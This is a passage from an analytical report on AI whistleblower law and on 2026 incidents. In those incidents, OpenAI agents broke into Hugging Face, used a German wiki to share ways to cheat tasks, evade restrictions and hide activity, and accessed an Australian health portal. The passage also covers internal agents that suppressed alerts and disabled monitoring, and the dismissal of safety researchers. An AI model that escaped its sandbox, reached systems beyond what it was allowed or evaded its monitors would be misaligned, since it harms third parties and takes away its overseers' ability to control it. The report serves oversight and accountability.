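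- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The change could still leave a temporary gap. A large developer would have at least a year after enactment to publish and follow a federal framework, but Section 9 has no such delay. If Section 9 displaced SB 53's duty immediately, the engineer's employer might have no enforceable duty to follow its framework until the federal duty began.

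Section 9 also has savings clauses, which preserve generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers. California's general whistleblower statute should therefore survive, as should the broader ones in New York and Illinois. Laws against deceiving consumers should survive too, so an employee might still be able to report that her company had lied about its safety practices.

SB 53's whistleblower section targets AI developers, so that clause would not save it. The section may survive anyway, because a ban on retaliation is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report incidents. A covered employee's right to report a catastrophic risk depends on the danger, so it would remain even if the state's reporting duties ended. The monthly updates to people who use a company's anonymous channel are more vulnerable, because Section 9 covers disclosures about risk management to any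 "other person".

Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no section on whistleblowers, so the engineer's protection would depend on state law or on Grassley's bill. The table shows the likely result if the engineer works in California and Section 9 displaces SB 53's duty to follow a framework.

| Bills that become law | Source of the duty to follow the framework | Protection for reporting the breach |
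|---|---|---|
| Neither | SB 53 | California's general statute |
| Whistleblower bill only | SB 53 | California's general statute; the federal bill too if she reasonably believes the company is ignoring a specific danger |
| FRONTIER Act only | Federal law, after a gap of at least a year | California's general statute |
| Both | Federal law, after a gap of at least a year | California's general statute and the federal bill |

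The sponsors argue that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). If Grassley's bill also passed, insiders could rely on the same federal duties and protection in every state. Many state politicians distrust this approach. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter from 203 state lawmakers opposing the three-year freeze in the June draft because they expected technology companies to use it in court against state laws. The article also shows that the federal government can stop a state law without pre-empting it. A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

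*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible House vote on a combined package in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would pre-empt only less stringent state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under her version, employees could still report violations of stricter state duties. But SB 53 is stricter than the FRONTIER Act on some points and weaker on others, so courts might have to compare the two laws duty by duty before employees could be sure which violations they could still report.

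## Incidents of 2026 that outsiders brought to light

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly got into computer systems outside the companies that built them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German-language wiki and gained access to an Australian government health portal. In each case, someone other than OpenAI told the public first. A Google model also entered the systems of three companies.

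### How each incident came out

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was running the agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff discovered the company's role on 20 July when they followed up an alert from its internal network. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

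In May, OpenAI's agents started using DseWiki, a wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They found more than 15,000 edits, in which agents traded ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. About half of the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The researchers saw that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. Reuters first reported the activity on 4 September, in an article that The Indian Express republished as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

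On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it noticed this in mid-August, while reviewing older training and testing activity because of the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says that on 10 September OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says OpenAI told reporters that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

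Much less is public about the Google incident. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article mainly about the Medicare breach, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The article doesn't name the companies or explain who revealed the incident. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such failures, so the news about Google probably came out later.

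| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public first | When an authority knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | By 8 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 10 September, from OpenAI |
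| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown, probably after late July | Unknown |

The next table counts the days from the start of each incident. The ranges for the wiki cover any start date in May. The figure for Google is based on the assumption that the test took place on 31 May and the news came out on 21 July or later.

| Incident | Days until the developer knew | Days until an authority knew | Days until the public knew |
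|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 5 at most | 5 |
| German wiki | Unknown | 130 at most | 96 to 126 |
| Medicare portal | About 58 | 84 | 98 |
| Three companies (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | At least 51 |

News of the attack on Hugging Face came out fastest, as the company noticed it and had every reason to report it. Services Australia noticed nothing, so it depended entirely on OpenAI to find out.

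The 84 days in the Medicare case divide into about 58 before OpenAI noticed and 26 after. If OpenAI had had to report within 15 days of discovery, California's deadline for a critical safety incident, Australia would have heard by about 30 August. That is 73 days after the agent got in, and only 11 days sooner than it actually heard. An insider's tip in mid-August could have eliminated the full 26-day delay. Neither the deadline nor a tip would have shortened the first 58 days, because nobody had found the incident yet.

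The Australian government also lost some time. Staff checked the public inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese's office learned of the breach only over the weekend before he announced it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach.

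### OpenAI's reasons for the delays

OpenAI's main explanation in the Hugging Face case is that it did not know its agents were responsible until 20 July. It then told the victim within a day.

In Australia, OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company that reports too early may have to correct itself, and officials may spend days on a false alarm. But the short email OpenAI eventually sent named an affected statistics page and outlined what the agent had done, which is enough for an agency to start checking its own systems.

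An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report about it. After the story appeared, the company wrote on X that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a developer intended. In the same post, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI responds after its AI agents went rogue*, it promised a framework within weeks. The lack of a standard is a fair reason for being unsure what to publish about a model that behaves oddly in a test, but a weaker reason for staying silent about thousands of messages on somebody else's website.

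Two of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four sources said that some investigators had wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity, but others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The employees' visits to the wiki support the claim that the company knew, but they don't show why it said nothing.

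Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying "we have not been as fast as we would have liked" (quoted in Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Since the summer, OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

### Gaps in the duty to report

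SB 53 probably did not require a report about any of the four incidents. KQED concludes that the law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, which hurt nobody. Developers must report a model that deceives them even if nobody is hurt, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's hacking tests, but that is debatable, since a test of hacking ability isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer.

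The wiki incident comes closest to meeting the definition. The agents there discussed how to hide their behaviour, and Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the messages suggested such conduct was not limited to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first and has an interest in the outcome. If OpenAI filed a report with California, outsiders wouldn't know, because the state keeps these reports confidential.

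Nothing reported suggests that the Medicare agent deceived OpenAI or caused any injury. The same is true of the Google model, so both cases seem to fall outside the definition, even though one involved a government's computers.

Whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident depends on which model was involved. The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, and the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), overstates the duty by saying that companies must report such threats immediately. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype it never intended to release, which would put it outside the Act on a narrow reading.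 The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a version of a commercial product running with reduced safeguards, so a regulator could argue that at least part of the incident falls within the Act.

Neither law would have sent a warning to Australia. California's reports go to a Californian office and the EU's go to Brussels, but the organisation that needs to check its systems may be in another country. Data breach laws don't fill this gap, because they typically put the duty to disclose on the organisation that lost the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but that no similar rule requires AI developers to tell the public what their agents have done.

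In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that it proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass other organisations' security, and maintain cybersecurity measures throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presents the request as a reversal. Diario TI is more cautious, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor asked for harmonised rules without naming SB 53.

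Better monitoring would address the 58 days in the Medicare case when OpenAI knew nothing. For the news to reach an authority, lawmakers would also have to widen the definition of a reportable incident, as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would.

### Two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that they needed quick testing to meet their release dates. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to Altman dated 29 October, citing The New York Times. Greg Casar of Texas, who led the group, had already written to OpenAI during the summer. The lawmakers wrote that the company's 31 August reply did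 not mention the warnings.

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several chances to act:

- On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission. Around then an internal team saw an agent doing so and exchanging messages with other agents.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
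- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, more than six weeks after the internal team's observation. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other. This fits the employees' complaint that monitoring was poor, but it also suggests a failure to pass on what the monitoring did catch.

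The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August had found similar claims in the press. In their letter, they quoted four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, who said the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. The attorneys general also cited earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The sources are anonymous and may include the two employees, so the accounts may not be independent.

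OpenAI later produced some of the best evidence that the employees had a point. In late October it reran the records of the breach through its new monitors, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that the safeguards already in its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The rerun was an easy test, because OpenAI built the new monitors after it knew what the attack looked like. The claim about existing safeguards is stronger evidence, because it means the company had suitable tools and did not use them in these evaluations.

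The two employees warned their superiors, as most whistleblowers do first. A formal report under OpenAI's policy on AI safety concerns might not have achieved more, because executives had apparently already decided to prioritize speed. SB 53's anonymous channel could have taken the concern past the executives to the directors, if the two were covered employees and believed in good faith that the lack of monitoring met the law's test.

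They could also have gone to California's attorney general. His office would then have known before the attack that monitoring was lacking, and could have asked OpenAI what it had promised about monitoring in its safety framework. It is hard to say whether officials would have pursued it, because nothing had visibly gone wrong yet and the company would have argued that it was free to decide how closely to watch its own tests.

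### What authorities did

Fifteen state attorneys general joined the demand for information in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They acted on public statements and press reports, and Pennsylvania's office wrongly stated that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July, when the company was testing it internally.

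California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. During his investigation, which began after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, so the public had heard of about a third of them at most. Many of the others may have been minor, since a loss of control isn't necessarily an attack, but outsiders can't check.

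Bonta asks for penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as one. OpenAI has more to fear from his requests that the court order it to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct.

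One of Bonta's allegations is close to SB 53's definition of a reportable deception. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

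Some descriptions of the Medicare breach conflict. In its account of the lawsuit, TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* refers to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. According to bzh.life, Marles said the Medicare portal held only aggregate statistics, with no personal medical data or bank details. His government was still checking whether the agent had affected three other health websites.

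In Australia, OpenAI's own email prompted Albanese to set up a taskforce for an urgent review. He said the investigation would also cover why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki by 8 September and was looking into it, according to LB.ua. OpenAI may have filed the report before or after the Reuters story exposed the incident on 4 September. The Commission had already sent information requests in August, after the Hugging Face breach became public.

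The October letter from members of Congress followed the security incidents and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. The lawmakers asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. A company does not have to answer a letter from individual members, and Koch writes that OpenAI had earlier refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents. After Democrats take control of the House in January, its committees will be able to compel answers by subpoena.

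Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, called for investigations in September. The Irish Times links their interest to Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic and the wave of warnings from AI workers that followed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry into AI developers.

Nothing made public so far connects any of these inquiries to a tip. Authorities keep tips confidential, so there may have been some. Insiders clearly influenced the inquiries through journalists. Officials quoted unnamed employees on the state of OpenAI's monitoring, and Congress learned of the two warnings from a newspaper. People who talk to the press this way usually have less legal protection than if they had given the same facts to the attorney general.

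### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project made its complaint about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex five months before the Hugging Face breach. Altman had called the model the company's first in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The safeguards the watchdog found missing were meant to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

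OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that a company should clear up any ambiguity before it releases a model.

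Even on OpenAI's reading, its defence depends on showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nolan reports that OpenAI has no definitive way to measure this and relies on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That gives some reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the new model had the kind of autonomy the framework describes, and only OpenAI has the full test results.

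California's attorney general has announced no finding on the complaint, and his November lawsuit centres on OpenAI's tests and its statements about safety.

In September the Midas Project made another complaint, described in Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the new framework only explained how its practices matched legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no separate assessment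 for loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents had exposed.

This complaint is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the ratings in the published reports. But OpenAI may have assigned the ratings without publishing them, in which case the dispute is about whether it had promised to publish them. An employee who worked on the assessments would know whether the ratings exist and, if they don't, could report that to the attorney general as a suspected violation of SB 53.

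## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers believe the company punished them for raising concerns and for working closely with outsiders. Much of the dispute concerns what an employee may tell an outside evaluator, who is neither a public authority nor a journalist.

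### From a suspected leak to the dismissals

Since late 2024, many AI models have written out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, lets people check some of what a model is planning. In 2025, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve this ability. A developer could lose it by changing a model's architecture, or internal design, so that the model reasons for longer without writing down the steps.

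A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes how the three came under suspicion. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

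OpenAI had also let the evaluator METR examine the Hugging Face breach and named Korbak to work with it. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Both men therefore had work reasons to be in touch with Greenblatt.

The main events that followed are not in dispute:

- On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused".
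- Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt.
- A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Koch dates this to 1 October, the day The Wall Street Journal reported it.
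- On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees.
- On 9 October OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals.

The letter urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its staff talk openly with other safety researchers. OpenAI accepted much of this. KJZZ reports that an unnamed research leader had already told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

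### The two accounts

| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What public evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext | OpenAI's motive |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it, and not only in work with an evaluator | They never shared it with anyone outside the company | What information OpenAI means, and who received it |
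| Contact with outsiders | Many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups | It was part of their jobs, and executives and board members knew about it | What OpenAI's rules allowed at the time |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | What the vanished messages contained |
| An executive's email | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI gave this as the reason for dismissing Wang, who had opened one email by mistake and reported it | What else, if anything, OpenAI held against Wang |

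OpenAI's statements became broader over time. It first accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 9 October it alleged a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express, but gave no details. Outsiders cannot check an allegation that names no document, date or recipient, though an employer may have good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting the secrets involved or the privacy of other staff.

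Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job," in a post quoted by Indian Express (2026). His role explains the contact but doesn't show that everything he told METR was within the rules. The letter acknowledges that OpenAI was developing some policies during the investigation. If so, Korbak may have had no clear rule to follow, which would weaken OpenAI's claim that he broke one.

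Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that all three deny leaking anything to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking if many innocent people use them. Suppose 24 people know about a secret design, one of them leaks it, and there is a 90% chance that the leaker uses disappearing messages. If 40% of the others use them too, finding them on someone's phone raises the chance that she is the leaker from about 4% to 9%. If only 5% of the others do, it rises to 44%. Korbak says the practice is common throughout Silicon Valley, which would put the figure closer to 9%. OpenAI may have had a stronger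 reason for suspicion, because it found the setting in chats with the person its investigators suspected. But the setting destroyed messages that could have cleared the researchers.

### Telling an evaluator is not telling an authority

METR is a private non-profit with no public powers. Neither California's general whistleblower statute nor SB 53 protects a report to an outside evaluator, even one the developer has invited in. The proposed federal bill wouldn't protect such a report either.

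OpenAI's own assurances also did not extend to disclosures to evaluators. In 2024 a spokesperson said the company's policy protected the right to raise issues with any "national, federal, state, or local government agency", according to Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). The federal immunity for trade secrets does not cover disclosures to evaluators either, so an employee who gives an evaluator a trade secret without permission could face a lawsuit as well as dismissal.

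Both California laws protect telling a colleague who has authority to investigate. The researchers could argue that telling METR was equivalent, because METR was investigating on OpenAI's behalf. But the laws require that colleague to be an "employee", and METR's staff are not OpenAI employees. The general statute also bars an employer from punishing someone because it believes she "may disclose" information to an authority. That might help the researchers if OpenAI feared that facts given to METR would reach the attorney general, but nothing public suggests that it did.

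European law is more permissive. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets a company have an outside organisation run its internal reporting channel, and reports to that organisation count as internal reports. A developer could give an evaluator this role, but an evaluator that only tests models or reads logs would not qualify.

The three would have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, and Balesni says he discussed opaque designs with a board member and a senior executive. All three worked on safety, so they could probably show they were covered employees under SB 53. The general statute applies even when raising the problem is part of the employee's job. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the general statute also applies when the recipient already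 knows about the problem.

The researchers would still have to show that they had reported something the law covers, such as a breach of OpenAI's safety framework or a catastrophic risk. An argument that the whole industry should avoid certain designs might not qualify, because a court could see it as advice about future policy. Much would depend on what the internal messages said, and they are not public.

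### What each side would have to prove

The researchers say OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them was a pretext, but in California they wouldn't have to prove that. The state's Supreme Court settled this for claims under the general statute in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Under that statute, as under SB 53, they could win even if OpenAI also had a genuine complaint about their conduct, unless the company proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

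The timing would help Balesni, because he was promoting his proposal in August and lost his job at most about two months later. California amended its Labor Code in 2023 to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected conduct, which may include reports under the general statute. OpenAI could reply that the news story and the leak investigation, which came in between, explain the timing just as well.

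How OpenAI treated other people would be better evidence. Its investigators also questioned people other than these three. If another employee had used Signal with Greenblatt, had never criticised the company and had kept their job, OpenAI would find it hard to prove that it dismissed people for using Signal. If it had previously dismissed someone for the same violation, and that person had raised no concerns, its defence would be much stronger. A court could order OpenAI to produce its records of such cases, along with the policies and the messages in which managers decided on the dismissals.

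The gap in protection for disclosures to evaluators could also give OpenAI a defence. If it proved that Korbak gave METR information he had no permission to share, it could admit that it dismissed him for talking to METR and still win, because that disclosure was not itself protected. His internal warnings would matter only if they had also influenced the decision and OpenAI could not show that it would have dismissed him for the violation alone.

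The engineer in the test case could face the same problem. If she tells a visiting evaluator that her employer never ran the promised evaluations, and the company dismisses her for saying so, she probably has no whistleblower claim. She would be safer reporting the missing evaluations to the attorney general first. The company could still punish her for speaking to the evaluator without permission, but if it knew or suspected that she had contacted the state, it would have to show that it did not punish her for doing so.

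### Secrecy and searches of personal phones

A company that has found a better architecture can lose much of its advantage if a rival learns how it works. It also has a legal reason to investigate leaks, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Leaks can also harm safety. Pachocki worried publicly about starting a race to build models that people can't monitor, and a report that such a design works well could encourage competitors to copy it.

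In court filings on 27 November, OpenAI accused Apple of obtaining its hardware plans through an employee who had returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. It also complained that Apple accesses former employees' personal devices and accounts to "monitor and ensnare" them. OpenAI itself asked staff to unlock their phones, though they were current employees rather than people who had left.

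An employer looking for the source of a press leak can easily find a whistleblower instead. If an employee has contacted an authority, her phone may contain messages to a lawyer, a confirmation email from a regulator or the address of an anonymous inbox. A security officer who opens the phone to read one chat may see these by accident. The employee cannot object to the officer reading a particular message without drawing attention to it, and she may look guilty if she refuses to unlock the phone at all.

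Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff to reveal personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text and instant messages. An employer may not punish someone for refusing an unlawful request. The law makes an exception for content that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI would probably rely on this exception, so a court would have to decide whether the company had good reason to suspect each person and whether it looked only at what it needed.

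In 2018 British financial regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a senior hire. SB 53 does not expressly ban such attempts. No public evidence shows that OpenAI was looking for someone who had reported to an authority, but other employees now know that it is willing to ask for personal phones.

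### Anthropic's terms for sharing with METR

Later in October, Anthropic announced it would give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak.

Under a rule like this, an employee knows she may talk to the evaluator and which subjects to avoid. If OpenAI had published similar terms, outsiders could have compared its accusations with those terms. Written permission would also help an employee in court, since a company would struggle to justify dismissing her for a conversation it had told her to have. But permission is not legal protection, and Anthropic can change the terms.

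The exclusion also covers the subject that worried the OpenAI researchers. An Anthropic employee who thought a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning could not describe the architecture to METR. She might be able to say that monitoring had become less reliable and suggest tests that would show it. METR could then measure the problem without learning its cause, but would find it harder to judge whether the next model would be worse. An official with a duty of confidentiality would be a better recipient for the details she had to withhold, provided the state employed someone who could understand them.

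People at OpenAI had already argued about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation, while Korbak wanted METR to have more access. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal raised concerns about steps OpenAI had reportedly taken to limit independent accountability, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*.

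Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September. Koch, AIWI's founder, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for doing so. The accusation assumes that the researchers shared only the kind of information OpenAI had promised to provide, which is disputed. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for pulling back from METR. OpenAI had not done so by late October, when it announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

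### Congress, California and the courts

Constantin reports that the twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Full answers would fill most of the gaps in the two accounts.

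OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly by the 13 November deadline or in the weeks since, though it may have answered privately. Congressman Greg Casar, who led the letter, had earlier called OpenAI's "unwillingness" to provide information "deeply concerning" after the company replied to his first letter about the summer's incidents, according to his office.

It is unclear whether House Democrats will investigate the dismissals once they gain subpoena power in January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers say they plan, and its entries from 24 November to 1 December concern other matters, chiefly Nvidia.

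California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about the safety of the company's testing. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't mention the dismissals, but it blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety and quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. The state accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If the state is right, officials need information from insiders more than usual, and would lose more if fear of dismissal kept insiders quiet.

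As of early December, no lawsuit by the three researchers or official inquiry specifically into their dismissals appears to have become public. It is too early to conclude much from this, because an employee in California normally has a year to complain to the Labor Commissioner about retaliation and can have up to three years to sue under the general statute.

### Earlier disputed dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what information they had allegedly leaked.

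*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner gave his version of events. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and technical secrets better against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for it. The main reason OpenAI later gave for dismissing him was that he had shared a different document with outside researchers. But he says the company told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI said in 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

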